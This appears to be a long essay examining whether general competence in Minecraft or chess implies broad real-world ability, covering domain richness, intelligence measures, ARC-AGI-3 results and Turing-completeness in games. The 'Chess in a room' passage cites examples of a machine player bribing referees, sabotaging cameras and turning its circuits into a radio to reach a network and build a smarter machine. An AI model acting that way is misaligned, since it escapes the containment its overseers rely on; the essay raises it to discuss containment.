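Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates the second condition with the problem of cooling a house in the eleventh century. People then would have understood running river water over the house's surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the facts that make it work. They could not have said how cold a room could get in August, however carefully they reasoned from what they knew.

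The phrase "relative to a given intelligence" means that the same domain can be rich for one agent and not for another. Noughts and crosses may be too complicated for a four-year-old to search. Draughts was too big for any computer to solve in 1990, but computers had solved it by 2007 under the same rules. An agent with unlimited computing power could search all of Go, as an adult can search all of noughts and crosses. The requirement reading of the completeness claim covers every possible agent, so it can't rely on this kind of richness unless it also limits how much computation the agent may use.

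Yudkowsky arranges his examples on a spectrum from narrow to rich: logical noughts and crosses, logical chess, logical Go, real-world noughts and crosses, the human brain, the Internet and the real world. In *Logical game*, he explains that a "logical" game is one in which we imagine that the universe contains only the board and two players, with the rules as its laws of physics. Oddly, this order makes noughts and crosses between two people with a pencil richer than logical Go.

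### Chess in a room

Suppose White has only a king left in a chess game, against Black's king and queen. White can't win in logical chess, but if the players are two people in a room, White can offer Black money to resign.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists many other options for White. White could annoy Black, choose moves that exploit how this particular opponent thinks, or switch the pieces while Black is looking elsewhere. White could also drug Black, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that Black appears to have cheated. If White is a machine, it could even use its own circuits as a radio, connect to a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter machine to help it.

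In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. One of the evolved circuits was a radio that picked up the signal from a nearby computer. The researchers thought they had set a narrow problem in electronics, but a process with no intelligence found a solution that relied on equipment outside the circuit.

Logical chess and chess played in a room have the same board, pieces and legal moves. The game in the room is rich because the player has a wider range of possible actions. Whether chess or Minecraft is rich or narrow therefore depends on what the player can do.

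Almost every real activity is rich by this standard. Yudkowsky points out that even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, so we generally have to imagine a logical game to find something indisputably narrow. Such a broad definition is sensible caution when trying to contain a dangerous machine, but it is far too broad for the completeness claim. Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was rich by this standard because it took place in a real building, with officials, cameras and an opponent who could get tired and suspicious, yet Deep Blue was a specialist and won by playing good chess.

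Yudkowsky's definition of a rich domain is based on what a clever player could do in it. Richness in this sense supports the completeness claim only when the goals or the opponents force players to use those wider options, because the claim is about what a player must be able to do to succeed. If chess tournaments allowed bribery and theft, a player who knew only chess would soon start losing.

The same gap appears in driving. An ordinary robot car deals with a realistic world, but acts only through its controls. If it hired a human driver instead, it would be acting in the real-world domain. According to Arbital, a generally intelligent AI should be able to do this, because an agent that can learn new domains can also learn new ways to act. This argument assumes general intelligence, but the completeness claim requires showing that success in a domain implies general intelligence.

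### What size leaves out

The other measures begin with the distinction that *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) makes between the complexity of an environment and the complexity of a task within it. A self-driving car may be surrounded by thousands of kinds of object, but moving forward one metre is trivial if it has a command for that. Winning a game of chess is much harder, although chess has only a few kinds of object. Adding something to an environment can make a task easier, as when a boulder in a maze blocks a wrong path.

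We can therefore infer little from the size of Minecraft's world until someone specifies what the agent has to do there. Varied goals matter because a designer with one goal can build everything around it. A chess engine only has to choose moves, so it doesn't need to represent cathedrals or customers. A program that has to build a cathedral and run a shop can't rely on the same shortcuts for both. The goals have to differ in more than quantity, since a thousand instructions to collect different numbers of wool blocks amount to one goal.

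Novelty is harder to define. Doctor and colleagues define it as anything that was not in an agent's earlier training environments, so the same thing can be new to one agent and familiar to another. They use eight levels, developed for an American military research programme: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. By these levels, most of the novelty in Minecraft's endless terrain is shallow, because a player who walks over an unfamiliar hill finds the same kinds of block behaving in the same ways. An office worker, by contrast, may come in on Monday to find a new tax rule, new software and a client whose goals have changed.

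Engineers can sometimes remove novelty instead of building an agent that can cope with it. Doctor and colleagues describe a planning system for a robot submarine, developed in a simulator where any change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the environment. In the open sea, readings vary constantly for unimportant reasons. A system like this keeps detecting discrepancies and replanning, and the submarine may freeze or drift off course. The solution was to simplify the readings before they reached the planner. The submarine could then work in open water with the same planner, which was no more general than before.

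Long chains of dependent steps are a different kind of obstacle, and they mainly test reliability. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and can't correct mistakes, it will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. NetHack is much harsher in this respect than Minecraft because death is permanent. But even an extremely narrow program can be reliable over a long chain. The endgame tables described earlier, for example, can play several hundred perfect chess moves in a row.

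Other people look like a more promising source of richness. A chess engine can largely ignore who its opponent is, because a winning move wins against anybody. On a shared Minecraft server, whether to lend someone a pickaxe depends on who they are, what they did last week and what they think of the lender. People also learn, so a trick that worked on them once may not work again. Doctor and colleagues observe that adding agents can make the number of possible states explode, but it matters more that people can talk and may ask for anything.

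### Concepts that carry over

The last feature is whether the things an agent learns about in a domain also exist outside it. The clearest discussion of this is an argument about Jacob Cannell's proposal to raise and test AI systems in simulated worlds, or "simboxes", before letting them out. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* describes simboxes of increasing complexity, from a text adventure run by a language model, to something like Minecraft, to worlds like those in *The Matrix*. Cannell thinks the exact physics of a simbox matters little, because an intelligent agent can learn whatever physics it finds.

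In the comments on the LessWrong copy, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, one reader objected that training an agent entirely in simulation would waste computing power compared with training it on human data. Cannell disagreed and cited programs that had learned games efficiently. The commenter janus replied that those games were toys, and that training a general AI would probably require a rich domain, which would take a lot of computing power to simulate. Language models avoid much of that computation because the text they learn from already contains the results of evolution and thousands of years of culture.

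Cannell answered that multiplayer Minecraft might already be complex enough, and janus agreed that it was, in principle. Conway's Game of Life was too. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, and patterns of these cells can work as a computer. But if such a grid is rich enough, richness can't be what makes a domain good for producing general intelligence. Janus accepted this and suggested that the important question was whether an environment already contains "abstractions adapted to intelligence", as human language does.

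A word such as "promise" or "poison" marks a distinction that generations of people found useful, and an agent that learns the word learns the distinction with little extra work. In the Game of Life, an agent would have to work out for itself which patterns were worth naming, and nobody knows how to get an agent to do that in a reasonable time.

To Cannell, the fairly obvious solution was to put the agent in a simulation with adults who talk to it and to one another, as they would around a child. He guessed that this might take at least ten years' worth of data, perhaps from a thousand volunteers giving a couple of weeks each. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that simulated agents can't learn language, but it also supports much of janus's point, because very little of the language would come from the blocks rather than the volunteers.

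NetHack is richer than its screen of typed characters suggests, because it describes things in English. A player who has read the Greek myths may guess that a mirror will help against Medusa, while a learning program that sees the mirror only as item number 217 may have to die many times to find out. Concepts learned from Minecraft can mislead a player about the real world. For example, if a player chops out the bottom of a tree trunk in Minecraft, the rest of the tree stays in the air.

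### Five domains compared

In the table below, chess and Go refer to the abstract games, and NetHack and Minecraft cover only what a player can do inside the game. The office work entries describe an ordinary job with colleagues and customers.

| Feature | Chess | Go | NetHack | Minecraft | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | About 5 × 10⁴⁴ | About 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Too many to list | Too many to list | No clear meaning |
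| Variety of goals | One | One | One main goal | Thousands, and players invent more | Many, often vague or unstated |
| Novelty | New positions | New positions | New dungeons, same rules | New terrain; on servers, new people and projects | New rules, tools and goals |
| Dependent steps | About 40 moves a side | About 105 moves a side | Tens of thousands of turns, with permanent death | From a few seconds to months, mostly with second chances | From minutes to years, with some mistakes permanent |
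| Other minds | One opponent, whom an engine can mostly ignore | One opponent, whom an engine can mostly ignore | None, only programmed monsters | None alone, many on a server | Nearly always |
| Concepts that carry over | Few | Few | Some, through English names and messages | Some alone, many more when people talk | Nearly all |
| Limits that the rules place on outcomes | Strict | Strict | Mostly strict | Strict for blocks, loose for people | Very loose |

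The domains in the table get richer roughly from left to right, but the features don't all change at the same place. Chess and Go differ in almost nothing except size and length. NetHack is less forgiving than Minecraft and has fewer goals, so which of them is richer depends on how much weight permanent death should have against a few thousand extra things to do, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. The features seem to change gradually and in broadly the same direction, with no obvious point beyond which a specialist would fail and a general agent would be needed.

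Free conversation is the best candidate for a threshold. Once players can talk, any subject can come up. Someone on a Minecraft server might ask another player to explain a tax form, and an agent whose goals include helping with whatever people ask would then need to do office work. This demands much more of the agent, but the demand comes from the people on the server, and a chat window without the game would create it too. The completeness claim is plausible for this version of Minecraft because the domain already contains a large part of what the agent is supposed to be able to do outside it. Yampolskiy's proof about the Turing test was so short for much the same reason.

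Single-player Minecraft, with thousands of different things to build, find and survive, is the harder case. It is richer than chess on most rows of the table, but it has no other people to bring in topics from outside the game. Whether it requires broad ability depends on which goals the agent has to achieve and how many of them it could achieve with a collection of separate tricks.

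## What counts as general competence within a domain

Being good at Minecraft could mean doing one famous thing in the game, or doing almost anything someone might ask for in it. The completeness claim is only interesting if competence has the broader meaning, but most feats that make the news are single achievements.

### From one diamond to a whole server

To mine a diamond in Minecraft, a player works up to an iron pickaxe and digs deep without falling into lava. The player has to navigate new terrain each time, but the steps never change. The MineRL Diamond challenge, an AI competition, set only this goal. Fan and colleagues list 1,581 goals that can be checked automatically, and mining a diamond is just one of them.

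Killing the Ender Dragon is longer and more dangerous than obtaining a diamond. The player has to get through several stages in a row, fight in two other dimensions and recover from mistakes. But the goal is fixed and anyone can look up the steps, so developers can prepare an agent for it in advance. Machines have now done both tasks.

Building what a stranger describes is a different problem, because the developers don't know the goal when they build the agent. The stranger might want a cathedral, a cactus farm or something like their grandmother's kitchen. For the kitchen, the agent has to understand the description and know about kitchens, which the game doesn't cover, and only the stranger can judge whether the result is right.

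Designing a working computer from redstone also requires engineering. One misplaced wire may make a calculator get every sum wrong, while a kitchen with a misplaced wall is still a kitchen. The game supplies signals and switches, but the agent has to supply the binary arithmetic, a plan for splitting the machine into parts, and some method for finding faults. The agent also has to produce the design, since copying someone else's plan block by block is much closer to following the diamond recipe.

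An agent governing a server of quarrelling players also has to deal with people who want incompatible things. One player says her neighbour stole her sheep, and he says they were eating his wheat. The agent's decision will change how both of them behave and teach everyone else what they can get away with. The job never finishes, and the players may not even agree on what counts as running the server well.

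A machine that has mined a diamond or killed the dragon has succeeded at one task in the domain and may be very bad at the others.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

To compare agents across many goals, someone has to combine the results into one score. The best-known formula for this comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

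Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(π, m), summed over every environment m in the set E.

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- m is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1 showing how well things are going.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
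- V(π, m) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in m. It also lies between 0 and 1.
- K(m) is the complexity of m, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(m)) is the weight of m. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's total score, or universal intelligence.

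The formula represents goals as rewards, so Minecraft with a reward for diamonds and Minecraft with a reward for killing the dragon count as two different environments. Infinitely many environments can't all be weighted equally, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They do this so that, on average, the formula gives higher scores to agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen.

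Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program can earn some reward in almost any environment. They also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

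Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can find K(m) in every case. K(m) also depends on the language the programs are written in, and switching languages can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

The weights are a bigger problem for judging Minecraft players. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is an environment that rewards the agent for pressing a different button from last time, which a very short program can describe. Minecraft would take far more than 10,000 bits to describe, but even at 10,000 its weight would be 2^(−10,000), a decimal point followed by about three thousand zeros, so mastering every part of the game would barely change an agent's score.

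We can get a more useful measure by keeping the environment fixed and summing over goals instead. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for achieving goal g and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is its probability of success, and the total becomes the sum of w(g) × q(g), the measure of general competence given earlier.

The remaining choice is how to weight the goals. Legg and Hutter's approach would favour goals that a short program can check. "Obtain a diamond" would therefore get a high weight, while "build a haunted house", which has no such check, would get almost none. Most of the weight would then fall on the goals that are easiest to prepare for.

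Even the fairer-sounding method of counting every goal equally depends on who wrote the list. Fan and colleagues took 1,042 of their 1,560 creative goals from YouTube tutorials, got 302 from the language model GPT-3 and wrote the other 216 themselves. With equal weights, about two-thirds of the score depends on what people like to make videos about.

### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose a domain has three goals: killing the dragon, building what a stranger describes, and settling disputes on a server. A specialist always kills the dragon but always fails at the other two. A generalist succeeds 60% of the time at each.

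| How to score them | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Worst goal only | 0 | 0.6 |

Both agents are the same in every row. The generalist scores 0.6 under any weights because it is equally good at everything. The specialist's score equals the weight on the dragon, so it wins whenever that weight is above 0.6.

The standard of success can also reverse the result. Suppose an agent must succeed ten times in a row, as in the strict standard for NetHack. If attempts are independent, the generalist does so with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, while the specialist still always succeeds on the dragon. With equal weights, the specialist now leads 0.33 to 0.006.

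Scoring agents on their worst goal excludes all specialists, but when the list has thousands of goals, it also excludes nearly every other agent. An agent that builds superbly but fights badly would score close to zero. A more sensible standard would require decent success on most goals of each kind, though someone would still have to decide how to group the goals.

The claim that general competence in Minecraft implies broad real-world capability therefore depends on how "general competence" weights different tasks and what standard of success it sets. If killing the dragon gets most of the weight, a program that can only kill the dragon can score highly, and the claim fails for the same reason as it does for chess. If most of the weight is on handling strangers' requests and other people's quarrels, and the standard requires success at a wide range of them, the claim is much more plausible.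 Anyone who makes the claim should specify the weights and the standard.

### What Stockfish can't see

Chess seems to avoid this problem because it has only one goal. But even there, it matters exactly what the goal is.

The chess engine Stockfish is rated about 3700, more than 800 points above the highest human rating ever. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position that it gets badly wrong. White has extra pieces, including rooks, but can't break through. Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game and is never forced to open the position by capturing. Chess players call this a fortress, and a beginner can see that it's a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until the game is close enough to a draw under the 50-move rule for its search to find it. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero, an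 engine based on a neural network, does no better.

A commenter on the post gives a mundane explanation. Fortresses are rare, and every change to Stockfish has to pass testing in a long series of games that the engine plays against itself. Code for detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the complication. The commenter thinks someone could fix the problem fairly easily if they accepted a slightly weaker engine.

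In effect, the developers weight each kind of position by how often it decides a game, so fortresses get almost no weight. That is reasonable for winning games, but if the goal is to judge any position correctly, Stockfish fails in cases that beginners get right. The post's lesson about dangerous AI is that a machine could defeat people overall while still having weaknesses that any of them could spot.

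People do things with chess besides playing it. They explain moves, teach children and invent variants, as Bobby Fischer did when he shuffled the starting positions of the pieces. If these count, it isn't obvious that anything has general competence in chess, because Stockfish can't teach or invent, and a good club coach who can do both would lose every game to Stockfish.

No single person or program has general competence if that means matching the best available performance at each goal. Thousands of people have it if the standard is a decent club coach, and a language model that can call on Stockfish probably has a good claim to it as well, although much of its ability would come from the engine.

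Widening chess in this way makes the claim that chess is AI-complete more believable. Someone who can show a bored nine-year-old why she keeps losing her queen must know something about children. But the extra demand comes from dealing with people rather than from the game itself, as it does with conversation on a Minecraft server.

### Buying skill

The measures so far are all of what an agent can do. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise skill at a fixed task as much as they like by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice.

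His example is a program that stores situations with good responses and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. This program barely generalises, yet with enough stored examples it could master any video game that can generate unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the team game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

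Strong chess was good evidence of broad ability only while all the players were people. Nobody is born knowing the game, so Chollet reasons that a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a machine can reach the same skill through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Leaving out the averaging over different courses of training, each task contributes

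value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the share of the solution already in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the solution has to go beyond the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. If training covers every situation that will come up, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence score, however well the system performs.

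Suppose two agents reach the same skill at an equally difficult new goal, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.7. Credit is divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.4 for the first agent and 0.8 for the second, so the first gets twice the credit.

This formula still weights each task by a value, and Chollet acknowledges that the choice of values is subjective. He also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when only the task matters. For example, a player who only wants an agent to kill a dragon has no reason to care how it learned to do so.

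### When nobody knows the goals in advance

Chollet's argument is strongest against a published list of goals, because developers can prepare for every item on it. He suggested training an AI on one game, having an independent referee produce variants that its developers have never seen, and measuring how much experience the AI needs to become good at each. New levels of the same game wouldn't be enough. For Minecraft, the referee might make sand float, change what each tool can dig, and then let strangers give the AI requests.

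An agent could be ready for unknown requests by learning quickly or by already knowing nearly everything that people are likely to ask for. Language models have a lot of such knowledge. If a stranger asks for a Taj Mahal built from blocks, a model that has read about the building may have very little left to learn. In Chollet's formula, this knowledge counts as a large prior and earns little credit.

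Breadth of skill matters for the completeness claim. Giving an agent skill at one task leaves it narrow, but an agent that has been given skill at practically everything people ask for is broadly capable, however it acquired those skills. It would still struggle with truly new tasks, so it makes sense to test both the range of its skills and its ability to handle tasks it wasn't prepared for.

The nearest thing to such a test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, abstract games from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks descended from Chollet's paper. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and work out what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses compared with people. In March 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reported that AI systems struggled to perform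 consistently without substantial outside help, while humans could reliably solve the games.

That gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9% for the model. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline was the median number of actions among those who completed each level. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than machines by this measure.

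The 99.9% came from a set-up that let Astra keep its internal reasoning between moves. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Neither change taught the models anything new about the games, so a low score may reflect the conditions under which an agent was run as much as the agent itself.

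Astra's result is good evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar goal quickly, which is what Chollet asked for. It is weaker evidence about his full formula, because counting actions measures only experience inside the game and leaves out anything the model learned or was given beforehand. The games are also small and predictable, with fixed goals for the player to discover. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra is generally intelligent.

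Two other papers question the approach more broadly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. *Continual-ARC* (2026) objects that the ARC tests measure learning within a single episode, so they don't check whether an agent retains a skill or gets better at similar tasks. Both matter when deciding whether to put an agent in charge of a Minecraft server.

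### Whether people are general

Some researchers deny that humans, the usual example of general ability, have it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution fitted humans to a limited range of tasks and that we can't see how limited it is. Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary programmer can now write a program that beats him. People are also far worse than bats at navigating by echoes.

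They would replace the goal of generality with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond us. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view, but don't want to use human performance as the yardstick. They expect the best results to come from specialists, because they think an AI that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry will probably do each worse than one built for it.

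Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already argued publicly that human intelligence isn't general, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had replied. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In response to LeCun's chess example, he said that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but people invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

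Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains could learn anything computable under ideal conditions, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That seems right, so appealing to what a brain could do in principle is a rather weak argument.

The point about invention is a better reply, because people learned to build jet engines even though nothing in the lives of hunter-gatherers prepared them for it. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well humans play chess, not on how many different things they can learn. The generalist in the three-goal example is general at 0.6. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes a similar argument from researchers there, who say that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual has either.

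The size of the "tiny sliver" also depends on how problems are weighted. It is tiny if every possible problem counts equally, but nearly all possible problems are arbitrary puzzles that nobody will ever have a reason to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues don't count them all equally either, since their definition covers only tasks outside the human range that have "utility", a term they leave undefined.

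Chollet's position is between the two and seems the most accurate. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for something like the African savannah and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they would die at once on Venus. Minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. People are capable across a broad range of tasks related to what they care about, but they are poor at many others.

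The completeness claim needs no more than that, since people do plenty of useful, unfamiliar work even though they can't echolocate or beat Stockfish.

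## What Turing-completeness shows about a domain

One argument for the completeness claim is meant to avoid having to choose goals and weights. People have built working computers inside Minecraft, and a computer can run any program. So in a sense the game contains every problem a computer could work on, and an agent that has mastered the game should be able to solve them all. The argument also seems to explain why Minecraft differs from chess, since nobody can build a computer out of the pieces in an ordinary chess game.

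The claim about computers is correct and rests on mathematics from the 1930s, but it implies very little about what a Minecraft player must be able to do.

### Turing machines

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine simple enough to reason about. It has a long tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a state, which is one of a short list of settings. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what to write in the cell, which way to move the head, and which state to enter next.

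A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs only one working state. The head starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or an empty cell, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve).

This machine can do nothing else, but Turing showed that some machines are universal. A universal machine reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape, along with that machine's input, and simulates the other machine step by step. This is why one computer can run different programs. Universal machines can be tiny. One designed by Yurii Rogozhin has two states and eighteen symbols, so its table contains 36 rules.

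A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. The usual way to prove this is to build a universal machine inside the system. The term describes what a system can compute, and whether minds are universal in some similar way is a separate question. Some problems, called undecidable, are beyond every Turing machine. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever.

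### A computer made of redstone

Players build computers in Minecraft from redstone, a material that carries signals along the ground. *Redstone*, a page from a University of Maryland course on digital logic, uses only three components. Redstone dust works as wire and is either on or off. A redstone torch supplies a signal, which fades out after 15 blocks. Repeaters restore the signal to full strength but add a small delay.

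A torch can also act as a NOT gate. As Minecraft 101's *Redstone Logic* explains, a torch attached to a block goes out when the block has power and is lit otherwise. Joining two lines of dust makes an OR gate, because the joined line is on if either input is on. The game has no ready-made AND gate, and MITRE's *Digital Logic in Minecraft* (2021) sets students the puzzle of making one from an OR and three NOTs. The solution is to attach a torch to each input, join the torches' outputs with dust, and run the dust into a third torch. If both inputs are on, the first two torches are out, the dust is dark and the third torch stays lit. If either input is off, its torch lights the dust and the third torch goes out.

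Without the third torch, the circuit is a NAND gate, whose output is off only when both inputs are on. Engineers can make every other kind of gate out of NAND gates. The University of Maryland's *The Importance of NAND* concludes that players can build an entire computer in Minecraft because they can build this gate.

A computer also needs memory, and CMSC 389E's *Latches* shows how to store one bit with two repeaters. While one repeater locks the other, the locked repeater keeps its value whatever signal arrives. Releasing the lock lets a new value in. According to the contents page of the course's *Digital Logic & Computer Architecture in Minecraft*, students then build an arithmetic unit, a bank of memory cells, and a counter that tracks the next instruction. Once an instruction can change that counter depending on an earlier result, programs can repeat or skip steps.

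*Minecraft Computer* describes a machine of this kind with eight-bit instructions. Three bits specify the operation and the other five usually give a memory address, so the machine can use only 32 memory locations. One of its programs displays the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, and stops when they become too large for the machine.

In September 2025 a player called sammyuri released a video of a small language model running in Minecraft's redstone. It took many months to build, according to GamesRadar+'s *Minecraft community stunned as mythical player vanishes for 3 years*. The model has 5,087,280 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Famed gamer creates working 5 million parameter ChatGPT AI model in Minecraft*. The machine measures 1,020 × 260 × 1,656 blocks, a volume of about 439 million blocks. The model's vocabulary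 has 1,920 words and word fragments, and it can take only 64 of them into account at a time.

The model takes about two hours to answer a question on a special server that runs redstone roughly 40,000 times faster than the normal game. At normal speed, that would be 80,000 hours, or a little over nine years, which roughly agrees with sammyuri's warning in *CraftGPT* that a response could take upwards of ten years. The answers are often ungrammatical or off topic. sammyuri trained the model outside Minecraft, in Python, and the redstone only does the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer.

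Strictly speaking, no redstone computer is Turing-complete, because Turing-completeness requires unlimited memory. Minecraft's world ends 30 million blocks from the centre and is only a few hundred blocks high, so it holds about 10¹⁸ blocks. The usable area is much smaller, because signals don't spread into parts of the world that the game hasn't loaded (*Redstone mechanics*). People call laptops Turing-complete even though their memory is also finite. They mean that a laptop could carry out any computation if it had enough memory and time, which is also true of Minecraft.

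### Cards, ants and web pages

If Turing-completeness were rare, it might still mark out a special class of domains, but it is extremely common.

Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells mentioned earlier, has short rules. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Some small patterns travel across the grid, and people use streams of them as signals in logic gates. They have built complete computers from those gates.

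*Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, the essayist Gwern's catalogue of systems that nobody designed to be computers, leaves out Conway's Game of Life because Conway chose its rules for their complicated behaviour. It also leaves out most games, on the grounds that someone who has seen logic gates in one game won't be surprised to find them in another. The catalogue does include Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward one step. It took 14 years for anyone to prove that this system is Turing-complete.

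Gwern's list also includes CSS, the language for setting fonts, colours and layout on web pages. CSS can reproduce Rule 110, a Turing-complete system made of a row of black and white cells. At each step, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. For years, somebody had to keep clicking a mouse to run the system, though the clicks only triggered each step. Gwern reports that the Chrome browser apparently hasn't needed the clicks since February 2026, and that someone has built a version of an ordinary PC processor in CSS.

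The most elaborate case is the card game Magic: The Gathering. *Magic* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) constructs Rogozhin's 36-rule machine from tournament-legal cards. Each creature stands for a cell of the tape. Its type represents the symbol in the cell, and its size shows how far the cell is from the head. At each step, one card weakens every creature just enough to kill the smallest, which is the one at the head. Another card then writes the new symbol by creating a creature of a different type, for example an elf when a basilisk dies. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (Dalaklis and Fields, October 2026) constructs a universal machine in a newer card game.

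Gwern explains all these cases by arguing that it is hard to write a useful system that isn't Turing-complete. To be Turing-complete, a system only has to reproduce a few dozen simple rules and store the results. If Turing-completeness were enough to make a domain AI-complete, anyone competent at styling web pages would have to be broadly capable in the real world, and so would a program that only styled web pages.

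A domain can also be very demanding without being Turing-complete. A typed conversation limited to 5,000 characters can go only finitely many ways, but holding one well on any subject is much harder than following the rules of Langton's ant, which is Turing-complete.

### Testing the argument

The argument about Minecraft goes like this:

1. Minecraft can host any computation.
2. Therefore, people can pose any computable problem in Minecraft.
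3. An agent that is generally competent in Minecraft can solve whatever people pose there.
4. Therefore, such an agent can solve any computable problem.

The completeness claim also depends on the premise that an agent able to solve any computable problem would be broadly capable in the real world.

Minecraft can host any computation, apart from the limits on memory, but a computation running in the game doesn't necessarily give the player a problem to solve. Suppose a designer wants a player to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to make 8,633. If the designer builds a redstone computer that finds them, the player only has to pull a lever and wait. The designer could instead build a circuit that lets the player enter two whole numbers greater than 1 and opens a door if their product is 8,633. The player would then have to work out that the numbers are 89 and 97.

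The same trick works for any problem whose solution a program can check, including proving a theorem, as long as the player has to enter the proof in a formal language. Many real-world tasks are harder to check. The trick doesn't work for writing a wedding speech, for example, because nobody can build a circuit that opens a door when the speech is moving.

The claim that a competent agent can solve whatever problems people pose also needs a limit. If the number on the door had 10,000 digits and no small factors, no known method would let an ordinary computer factor it in a reasonable time. If general competence required opening every door, no agent would have it, and the completeness claim would be true only because no agent met its condition. General competence can sensibly require only that an agent solve a good share of the problems it is given.

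The main flaw in the argument from Turing-completeness is that it confuses what an environment can express with what its goals require. A problem isn't part of the goal distribution just because someone could build it out of blocks. Minecraft players can build computers out of redstone, but ordinary success in the game doesn't depend on it. A player can kill the Ender Dragon, build a cathedral and run a wheat farm without building a circuit or knowing what a NAND gate is.

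Churchill and colleagues acknowledge that players can construct Turing machines in Minecraft, but say that those machines "have no strategic relevance". They wanted a computation that decided who won. In their Magic construction, the first player wins if and only if the Turing machine it simulates halts, so no program can predict the winner in every such game.

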